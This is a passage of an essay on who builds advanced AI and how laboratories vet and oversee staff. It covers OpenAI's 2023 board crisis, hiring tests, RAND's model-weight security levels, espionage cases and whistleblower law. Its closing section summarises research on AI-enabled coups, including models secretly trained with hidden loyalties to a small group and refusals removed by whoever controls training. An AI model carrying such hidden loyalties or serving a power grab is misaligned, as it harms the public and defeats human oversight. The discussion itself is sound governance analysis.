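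A year later OpenAI set up a company in which investors and staff could hold a stake with capped returns. It advised investors in the company's founding documents to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive, which gave a few directors, most of whom held no shares, formal power over a business that soon needed billions of dollars. The nonprofit's own revenue fell from $33 million in 2017 to $11,728 in 2021, according to filings published by ProPublica. Three of its directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, received no pay from 2021 to 2023.

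Unpaid directors are harder to influence with money, but they have other jobs and depend on the chief executive and staff for nearly everything they know about the company.

### Anthropic's founders choose each other

Amodei and Olah, who had both been at the 2015 dinner, were well paid at OpenAI. Amodei, its research director, received $384,167 in 2018, and Olah earned about $420,000 from OpenAI's organizations in 2019. They left with several colleagues at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021.

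The founders had already worked together for years, far longer than Muehlhauser's three-month trial. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish were physicists who had helped show that a language model's errors fall predictably as developers add computing power and data and enlarge the network. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model. Olah studied what happens inside neural networks, Jack Clark was a former journalist who worked on policy, and Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, had managed people and safety teams. The team was suited to building very large models and had almost nothing in common with the group of logicians the Institute had planned.

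Safety counted for more in Anthropic's founding than in DeepMind's or OpenAI's. Dario Amodei later explained that the group believed models would keep improving as they grew, but that size alone would not give them good values. People who held both beliefs and trusted each other left OpenAI together. Choosing staff this way selects well for shared purpose, but friends who agree on the main question may not notice if they are wrong about it. Yudkowsky's Singularitarians faced the same risk. Anthropic was a company from the start, so no public tax filing shows what it paid its first staff.

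Anthropic's founders registered it as a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In September 2023 they announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a further check. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic, and the trust gains the right, in stages, to elect a majority of the board. Christiano was one of the first five trustees. The arrangement protects the public purpose against ordinary commercial pressure, but shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent if nearly all of them agree.

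### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's safeguard was the first to be tested. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid", which *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024) also quotes. Four of the six directors, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever, made the decision. Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company that day.

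The board gave the staff almost no further explanation. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By Monday more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. He replaced Emmett Shear, who had been chief executive for about two days and was paid $3,720, according to the tax filing for that year. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to join the new one.

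On one reading, the staff corrected a serious mistake. They knew Altman and the company much better than three part-time directors did, and the board had put their work at risk without telling them why. It had not prepared a successor the staff would accept or warned its largest investor. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

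On the other reading, people with a financial stake defeated the only body meant to overrule them. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost some of them millions. The directors also had more evidence than they made public. Sutskever later testified in Musk's suit that he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page document accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Toner has said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. OpenAI's structure was meant to let the board act against the company's commercial interest. When executives warned Toner that the company might fall apart, she replied that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission.

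The number of signatures can't settle why staff signed, because loyalty, anger, fear of losing colleagues and fear of losing money all led people to sign. Sutskever and Brockman had admitted in 2017 that the prospect of money had kept them quiet about control, which is a good reason not to dismiss money as a motive. But the board's silence did much of the damage. Staff might have supported the decision if the board had explained it well, and an overseer that can't persuade any of the staff is in a weak position even when it is right.

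On both readings, the staff held the power. In 2017 Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they expected the company to matter more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. In 2023 nearly all the staff acted together, and they had more power than the board. Several laboratories wanted to hire them, and the board could not have carried out its mission without them, even with legal control of the company. OpenAI had chosen its staff for rare skills and paid them partly in shares. It had never asked whether they would accept a decision by the nonprofit that cost them a lot of money. Anthropic's trust has the same weakness, since its trustees may choose directors but cannot make the staff stay.

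According to The Decoder, Musk complained in his suit that Altman had hand-picked the new directors and that they lacked the expertise to judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The directors are now paid, and several received about $140,000 each in 2024. Sutskever left in May 2024. In August, Schulman moved to Anthropic and Brockman began a sabbatical. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) wrote *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* the same month.

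## Screening staff for competence, character and security, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's founders had worked together for years, but most of the engineers they needed by late 2023 were strangers to them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also hiring more people than any founder could get to know. All three companies wanted able and trustworthy staff, as the early projects had. They had much more money to attract such people, but a dishonest employee could also steal much more from them.

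### Work tests that AI models can pass

In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus on far more hardware than it had used before. It was short of performance engineers, who make programs run faster on specialized chips. Tristan Hume, who helps lead the performance engineering team, asked people on Twitter to get in touch, and more promising candidates replied than the staff had time to interview. Hume then spent two weeks designing a take-home test, as he recalls in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026).

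In the test, candidates had four hours to rewrite a slow program for a simulated chip so that it ran in as few clock cycles as possible. The chip could carry out several instructions at once and apply one instruction to many numbers, but the original program did everything one step at a time. Candidates didn't need experience with deep learning, and they could use AI tools, as they would in the job.

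The simulator counts the cycles, which avoids Yudkowsky's difficulty that the examiner had to be as good as the candidate. Some of the best entries used tricks that Hume had not thought of. About 1,000 people completed the test over the next year and a half, and Anthropic used it to hire most of its performance team, including several of its best engineers straight from their first degrees. The top scorer in the first group soon found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch. This evidence is encouraging, but Anthropic only saw how well its hires did, and some of the people it rejected might have done just as well.

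Anthropic's own models were the test's main weakness. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then had to change the test repeatedly.

| Test | What Claude did | What Hume did next |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem, four hours | Claude Opus 4 beat almost every human candidate. | He started the problem at the point where the model began to struggle, and cut the time to two hours. |
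| Second version, two hours | Claude Opus 4.5 passed within an hour and equalled the best human score by the end. | He looked for a different problem. |
| Rearranging data on a chip, based on his own work | Claude Opus 4.5 solved it when it had longer to think. | He dropped it. |
| Puzzles with a tiny, strange set of instructions | Claude Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle he tried. | He adopted it. |

Some colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted candidates to show what they could add in a setting that resembled the job. Others suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude alone. But candidates spend about half of the two-hour test understanding the problem, so their best strategy might be to let Claude work and watch.

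The puzzles are hard for AI because they are unlike the problems in its training data, but this also makes them less like the job. Hume says Anthropic's performance engineers now spend much of their time on hard debugging, designing systems and checking that results are correct, none of which is easy to test in two hours. Early scores on the puzzles matched the quality of candidates' past work quite well. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so AI may now be able to solve them.

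Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* forbids AI in most other tests, both at home and in live interviews, unless Anthropic says otherwise. Nobody watches candidates at home, so this rule puts honest applicants at a disadvantage whenever the model is better than they are. Google took a different approach in 2025, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it would bring back at least one in-person interview.

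### Good character and very large offers

After leaving OpenAI in 2024, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. It had about ten employees that September, when it raised $1 billion. In a Reuters interview carried by Business Day (2024), Gross said the company spent hours checking whether candidates had "good character". It valued extraordinary ability over credentials or experience.

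Muehlhauser listed trustworthiness as a requirement in 2012, but Safe Superintelligence is unusual in saying that it spends hours assessing whether a candidate is trustworthy before hiring them. It has not published what it asks or how it decides. A long conversation may reveal arrogance, or an interest in fame rather than the work, but is less likely to expose a capable liar, who has good reason to prepare.

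The larger laboratories also ask about motives. OpenAI has told applicants that it looks for agreement with its mission, and Anthropic asks them why they want to work there. Anthropic's advice to candidates includes an example of how to ask Claude for a study guide covering AI safety and likely interview questions. This is fair to people who are new to the subject, but it makes a good answer weaker evidence of conviction, because a candidate can now learn the right attitude in an evening rather than the few months it could have taken a follower of SL4.

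Job offers from competitors also tested staff. In the summer of 2025 Meta set up a laboratory to build superintelligence and tried to hire its researchers from competitors. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Several OpenAI staff moved to Meta within weeks, although one of them, Lucas Beyer, denied receiving such a bonus. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years, then accepted after Meta doubled it. OpenAI had paid Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016, which seemed extraordinary then.

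Dario Amodei said Anthropic would not match these offers person by person, because it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally good colleague just because Meta had picked them. He said many of his staff had refused to talk to Meta. They may well have stayed because they believed in Anthropic's purpose, but they also held shares in a company whose valuation tripled to $183 billion between March and September 2025, so refusing a huge offer was less of a sacrifice than it seems.

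According to Ashcroft's *Ilya Sutskever snubbed Meta takeover and takes helm at Safe Superintelligence*, Meta also tried and failed to buy Safe Superintelligence, but it did hire Gross. Gross, who had described the company's character vetting, left about a year after helping to found it. Changing jobs is not a sign of bad character, and there is no suggestion that he took anything improperly, but this is the kind of departure that had worried Muehlhauser.

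### Insider risk and RAND's five levels

Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals, sabotages, leaks or misuses a project's work. At an AI laboratory, the most valuable target is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has them can run the model without repeating the training and without the developer's safeguards.

The policy research organization RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies, for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The paper proposed five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker, with stricter personnel measures at higher levels.

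| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main personnel measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new staff |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Regular training, and drills to find people who ignore the rules |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Background checks for everyone, and extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Monitoring like that of staff who handle US nuclear weapons, occasional integrity tests, and vetting of investors |
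| 5 | The most important operations of the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone, and the company protects people who handle sensitive material |

RAND's advice first covers insiders at level 3, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at level 2. Most of the level 3 advice is about what staff can do rather than what kind of people they are. At most 100 people should be able to run their own programs on the weights, and a computer would limit how much data they can take out. At most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

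RAND's limit on output shows how this can protect the weights even from someone who passed every check. Suppose a model takes up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and each researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month. A lone thief would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to take the whole model, while 50 researchers working together would need 20 months. But thieves can compress weights, and a model stored at a quarter of the size often works nearly as well, so the 50 might need only five months. RAND therefore recommends a large safety margin.

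Some experts insisted that model weights cannot be secure if more than a few dozen people can access them, while others thought such a small group unnecessary or unworkable. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs full access to the weights. A strict cap could therefore reduce safety by keeping out researchers who are trying to find out whether the model is dangerous.

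### What the laboratories have adopted

The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had stepped up their screening of staff and recruits for fear of Chinese espionage. A year later it reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal rules. Staff working on a new model could discuss it only with colleagues admitted to the same project, and some rooms opened only to particular people's fingerprints.

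Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It reported more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to approve access to model weights and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders who could already reach the systems that process the weights. Anthropic was probably being realistic about what it could stop, but these insiders could do the most harm.

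In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. The speaker pointed out that the companies do not publish which level they have reached. If the guess was right, many laboratories were only beginning to adopt the measures meant to stop a dishonest employee.

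### The cases so far

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to prosecutors, he began copying confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers in May 2022, and the head of a Chinese start-up offered him a senior job the following month. Over a year he uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account. He avoided detection partly by first pasting their contents into a notes program and converting the notes to PDFs. He later founded his own AI company in China.

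Google noticed another upload in December 2023 and questioned him. He signed a statement that he had deleted the files. A few weeks later Google learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. It then searched his network activity and found the earlier uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning his badge so that he seemed to be at work. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

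A check in 2019 would almost certainly have missed this, since Ding began copying three years later. Screening every six months might have caught the outside job, although it depends on staff telling the truth or leaving traces that an investigator can find. Better monitoring of uploads and tighter access would have been more useful. At the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not secrets because thousands of Google employees could see them. This didn't persuade the jury, but it is a fair criticism of how Google kept the documents.

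The OpenAI case is still open. On 30 September 2026 the company found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that suspicion fell on an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. Footage showed him near the room about six times that month, although he had no permission to use the room. OpenAI put a camera inside, which the FBI says filmed him checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

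Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting oral communications, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Prosecutors say his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens recorded at OpenAI. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, his country of citizenship. A judge agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Jury selection begins on 20 January 2027.

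An ordinary background check on the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room would have found little to worry about. By the time of his arrest he had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and been a permanent resident since 2020, as Ortutay and Marcelo report in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with him throughout 2025 and 2026 and tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Some of this alleged contact came before he joined OpenAI in July 2025, so a very intrusive check might have found it. But many engineers receive job offers from abroad, and an offer is not evidence of spying. If the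 jury acquits him, there may have been nothing incriminating for a check to find.

RAND's third level includes regular searches of the premises for unauthorized devices. These searches defend against a hidden microphone much more directly than limits on access to weights, which would not protect the valuable things people say in meetings.

Some leaks come from people the laboratory never hired. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online without permission. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Screening Mistral's own staff would not have covered this person, so the company could have prevented the leak only by keeping the model's weights on its own computers, as RAND recommends.

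OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 is harder to classify. OpenAI accused him of leaking. He said he had shared a document of ideas about safety and security with three outside researchers after removing the sensitive part. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security. Testing his commitment to safety before hiring him would probably not have prevented this, since he was plainly committed to it. Someone who cares deeply about the risks may be more willing to take concerns outside the company, so an employer needs a way to tell a harmful leak from whistleblowing, which the law may protect.

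### Why a good screen flags mostly innocent people

Spies are hard to find even with a fairly accurate test, because there are so few of them. The US National Research Council explained this in its 2003 study of the polygraph, or lie detector, which several American agencies use to screen staff. The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test that catches 8 of the spies but also wrongly flags 16% of the other employees.

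There are 9,990 innocent employees, so the test flags

9,990 × 0.16 ≈ 1,598

of them. With the 8 spies, that makes 1,606 people under suspicion, and only one in 200 of them is a spy:

8 / 1,606 ≈ 0.005

The test provides some information, because spies make up 1 in 1,000 of all employees but 5 in 1,000 of those it flags. But the agency must investigate about 1,600 people to find 8 spies, or dismiss 1,598 honest employees along with them. The other 2 spies pass and may then attract less suspicion. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

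Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but misses more spies. By the study's calculation, if the agency accused only about 40 people, it would catch 2 of the spies and miss 8. Repeating the test helps only if its mistakes are independent. If they are, requiring people to fail twice would leave about 256 innocent people and 6 spies under suspicion, or roughly one spy in every 41 suspects. But the same mistakes would probably recur, because someone who is anxious in one test is likely to be anxious in the next, and a calm liar is likely to stay calm.

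No AI laboratory is known to use polygraphs, and nobody knows how accurate character interviews are, but the calculation applies to any such screen. If two of a company's 2,000 staff were harmful, a test this accurate would wrongly flag about 320 people, too many to investigate thoroughly. An interviewer who has vetted hundreds of people without meeting a thief also has no experience of recognising one.

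Background checks are still worthwhile because they can establish facts, such as a false identity, an invented degree or a conviction for fraud. Screening may also deter some people from applying, or from stealing later. RAND recommends integrity tests mainly for this reason, since it is unclear how well they predict misconduct. RAND also cites a US Defense Department report on employee theft, in which someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of the cases that ended in conviction. Having colleagues who know how to report such behaviour may therefore help more than a better interview.

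### Limiting what one person can do

A company can reduce the danger much further by giving fewer people access. Suppose the same company of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, screens no one and chooses 20 employees at random to be able to copy the weights. The chance that at least one of the 20 is a spy is about 2%. It rises to about 10% with 100 people, and to 100% if all 10,000 have access.

Requiring two people to approve each copy helps even more. If the company picks two of the 10,000 at random, the chance that both are spies is

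(10 / 10,000) × (9 / 9,999) ≈ 0.0000009

or slightly less than one in a million.

These figures are too optimistic, because companies do not choose people at random. A spy will try to get a job with access, and a foreign agency will try to bribe or threaten someone who already has one. An honest colleague may approve a request without reading it. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the company is still much safer than it would be if any single employee could copy the weights.

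Limiting access also makes screening more practical. A test that wrongly flags 16% of people would flag about 3 in a group of 20, few enough to investigate carefully and fairly. This is a good argument for RAND's arrangement, in which everyone gets a basic check and only those with access to the weights get extensive screening.

Limiting access to ideas is much harder. A method for training a better model may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and researchers need to discuss it to improve it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), recommends compartmentalization, or dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Above the report's third level, this would involve vetting to government standards, isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel. Experts consulted for the report rated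 risks from people, including careless talk at conferences, as highly feasible for every kind of attacker to exploit.

Wilson claimed that AGI work could not be divided. That was wrong about the engineering of large models, which thousands of people now share, but research may still suffer if people cannot see each other's work. Colleagues also catch each other's mistakes, as Corwin pointed out, so a laboratory that limits too tightly what each employee can see may keep its secrets but fail to notice that a model is unsafe.

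### Suspicion by nationality

Ding was a Chinese citizen, and Alfozan is a Saudi one. Their cases could be used to argue that laboratories should be wary of hiring from countries whose governments spy on them. Critics object that this would unfairly treat people as suspects because of where they were born, and would drive away people the laboratories need.

The base-rate calculation supports the first objection. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 employees come from such countries, and that 8 of the 10 spies are among them. Even though this assumes a very strong connection between nationality and spying, dismissing all 2,000 would remove 1,992 innocent people and leave 2 spies. Ames and Robert Hanssen, who did some of the worst damage to American intelligence, were born in the United States and had security clearances.

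The US Justice Department has already tried a programme aimed at one country. Under its China Initiative, which began in 2018, it charged several scientists over their links to Chinese institutions. Some of the cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, and the department ended the programme in 2022. It said it had found no bias in its decisions, but admitted the programme's name had helped create a harmful perception.

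Losing talent is also a serious concern. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. A company's public statements can help drive some of them away. Yao Shunyu, who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, said that Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation" was about 40% of his reason for leaving.

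People who favour closer checks reply that the threat is real and greater for some employees than for others. China's intelligence law requires citizens to cooperate with its agencies, and some governments threaten the families of people living abroad. An honest employee with parents in such a country may face pressure that a colleague with parents in Ohio does not. On this view, ignoring nationality altogether puts both the laboratory and the employee at risk. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's personnel staff had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. If that is accurate, they dismissed a legitimate question about security.

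The reply is right about the pressure, but the pressure does not justify excluding people. A laboratory can ask everyone about outside jobs, foreign payments and attempts to recruit them. It can also promise that employees will not lose their jobs for reporting threats to their families, because people who expect to be punished have good reason to keep quiet. Limits on copying the weights protect against both frightened and greedy employees, and they apply equally to the colleague from Ohio.

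## Who should build AGI and who should oversee the builders, 2023 to 2026

Screening staff and limiting what they can copy protect a laboratory from its employees, but do nothing about leaders who may be careless or may want more power than others would willingly give them. Since 2023 the argument over who should build AGI has therefore been more about institutions than individuals. Some people would leave the work to competing companies under outside checks, and others would give it to the US government or to an alliance of democracies. MIRI, which once advertised for seed AI programmers, now thinks nobody should build AGI yet.

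### Companies, a government or an alliance

Companies already build the leading models, so the view that companies should build AGI will prevail if nobody acts. Two of its best-known defenders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, run such companies. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him as writing that the evaluators would report incidents, check that the company kept its safety commitments, and examine its training methods as well as its finished products.

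The best argument for having competing companies is that they divide power. None of them can give orders to the others, and a researcher or customer who distrusts one can go to another. But competition also discourages caution. A company that stops for six months to investigate a worrying result may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and companies can drop voluntary promises that become too burdensome.

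Leopold Aschenbrenner thought no start-up could handle a machine far more intelligent than people, and he compared leaving the job to a company to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. In it, he predicted that the US government would take charge by 2027 or 2028 and move a few hundred leading researchers to a secure site.

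His main argument was that private companies could not keep their weights and algorithms from Chinese intelligence, and that without a secure lead the United States would have no time to spare for safety. A government can demand security clearances, guard the buildings and prosecute leakers under secrecy laws. These measures cover much of what RAND recommends at its highest security levels. He also trusted a military chain of command, checked by courts and Congress, more than a chief executive.

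Critics reply that a national project might frighten other countries into racing harder or attacking it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected rival states to sabotage any country's bid for an AI that could dominate them. A single project would also leave researchers with concerns no competing laboratory to join. Recruitment would be harder too, because American security clearances normally require citizenship and many of the best researchers come from abroad.

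The philosopher William MacAskill proposed in 2026 that several democracies build AGI together, with the United States in the lead. One model for this is Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with 61% of the votes, and its share fell as more countries joined. Foreign governments would have their own people in the project and a say in its rules, so one country's leader would find it harder to take control of the AGI. Countries that expect a share of the benefits would also have less reason to start their own projects.

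Governments might take years to negotiate such an arrangement, though, and the United States has little incentive to share its lead. Each partner would also have to trust the others' vetting. The physicist Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British mission to the Manhattan Project. The Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable, and he gave details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. An alliance of democracies would still exclude China, so it might not end the race that worries critics of a national project.

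### From recruiting a team to asking for a ban

After its secret research largely failed in 2020, MIRI had no plan it believed in. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Two months later he listed 43 reasons for pessimism in *AGI Ruin*. One was his old point that the builders must succeed on their first critical attempt.

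Another reason was that Yudkowsky no longer thought it would work to pay famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each to study alignment. They had proved themselves in subjects where people can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, and he doubted that their talent would carry over to a subject where nobody can. Readers had told him and Muehlhauser something similar about olympiad medallists a decade earlier.

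In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity's survival, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to track AI chip sales and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an air strike.

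MIRI adopted the same aim. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy, then public communication, then technical research. Most of its remaining theorists left that year, and it recruited writers and AI governance specialists instead. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made their case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a ban on the grounds that alignment research was advancing much more slowly than the power of AI, and that developers cannot read a trained model's goals from its code. They also thought it did not matter who built the machine, because a careful democracy would lose control of it just as a careless company would. This extends Yudkowsky's 2008 view that poor understanding was a greater danger than bad motives. If nobody has the necessary understanding, vetting cannot find the right people, and there is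 no benefit in building the machine first.

A ban needs the kind of law Yudkowsky had once opposed. MIRI's governance researchers drafted a treaty in November 2025 that contains a fairly clear rule of the kind he had challenged Hibbard to name. It would prohibit any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a hidden cluster of 16 would reach the limit after

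10<sup>24</sup> / (16 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 6.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds

or about two years at full speed. Inspectors would therefore have some time to find it.

Better algorithms could make this rule ineffective by producing equally capable AI with far fewer operations. The draft treaty would also restrict research on such algorithms, but that restriction would be much harder to enforce. Yudkowsky himself objected in 2002 that attempts to slow AI would hold back the most careful builders first. A treaty avoids this problem only if the United States and China both sign it and each can check what the other is doing.

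A ban also delays whatever good AGI might do, and someone has to decide when to lift it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that biotechnology will one day make some people intelligent enough to solve alignment. Their plan is much like Muehlhauser's from 2012, when he wanted to create "superhero mathematicians", except that it relies on gene therapy instead of summer camps.

Some campaigners have turned to the courts as a quicker route. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. They asked the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and cited company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Even a complete victory would stop only the companies they sued, not developers in China.

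### Staff who can refuse or report

Companies, governments and alliances all need large staffs to build AGI with current methods. This gives the public a protection it would not have had against Wilson's lone architect, because some staff may refuse to cooperate or may tell outsiders what is happening. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. OpenAI's staff showed even more power in 2023 when they forced Altman's return, although they used it against a board that was meant to protect the public.

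A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that *n* people know about a dangerous secret, and that each has an independent chance *p* of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each person on a project independently has a 5% chance of reporting wrongdoing, the chance of at least one report is about 40% with 10 people and more than 99% with 100. The chance that at least one person is a spy also rises as more people gain access. A laboratory that limits a project to 10 people to keep out thieves therefore also loses most of its potential witnesses.

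The figures are valid only if people decide independently, which colleagues don't do when they hold the same shares and fear the same lawyers. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and had threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it would not take anyone's shares.

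Kokotajlo and 12 other current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that June. Six of them signed anonymously. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers that worried them were perfectly legal. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money.
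- They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against someone who went public after other channels had failed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at developers of the most powerful AI models. Developers may not punish a covered employee for warning the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over the matter, or use a contract to prevent such a warning. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk". This means, roughly, the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do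 over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates for the person who made the report and quarterly updates for the company's directors.

SB 53 protects fewer people than the signatories wanted. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem while doing other work may have to rely on more general laws. It also does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist after the official channels fail. Even employees with legal protection may stay silent because they are afraid or because they are comfortable in their jobs.

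### When the staff are programs

Anyone who has tried to seize a country has needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep things running, and many attempts have failed because too few of them cooperated. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection altogether, because a small group would not need those people's consent if AI systems could do their work.

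They described three ways this might happen. A leader could replace staff with AIs that are openly loyal to him. A few people could secretly train a model to serve them, then wait for the army or the civil service to adopt it. Or a group could keep the strongest AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and break into computers far better than its opponents could. The secret approach is the most relevant to vetting, because a laboratory that leaves its training work to AI may have nobody able to notice a hidden loyalty its leaders have added.

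OpenAI is trying to automate that work. According to its September progress report, *Research acceleration* (2026), its systems can now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that when its agents were given tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March.

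The average covers very different results for different kinds of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they think an agent can manage, so the 46% figure does not mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users used up to $23,000.

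Even so, the 79% matters to the argument about coups, since a person watching a training run might notice something its managers would prefer to hide. In September OpenAI stressed that people still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. That is reassuring about accidents but less so about an abuse of power, because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar feared that a few people would make the decisions while programs carried them out.

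AI staff could in principle be better witnesses than human staff. Developers can train a model to refuse to help with a coup and can record everything it does. The three researchers recommended both, along with inspections for secret loyalties and a rule that several groups share access to the strongest systems. But whoever controls the training can also remove the refusal. A thousand copies of one model are also likely to make the same choice, so they count as one person in the calculation above.

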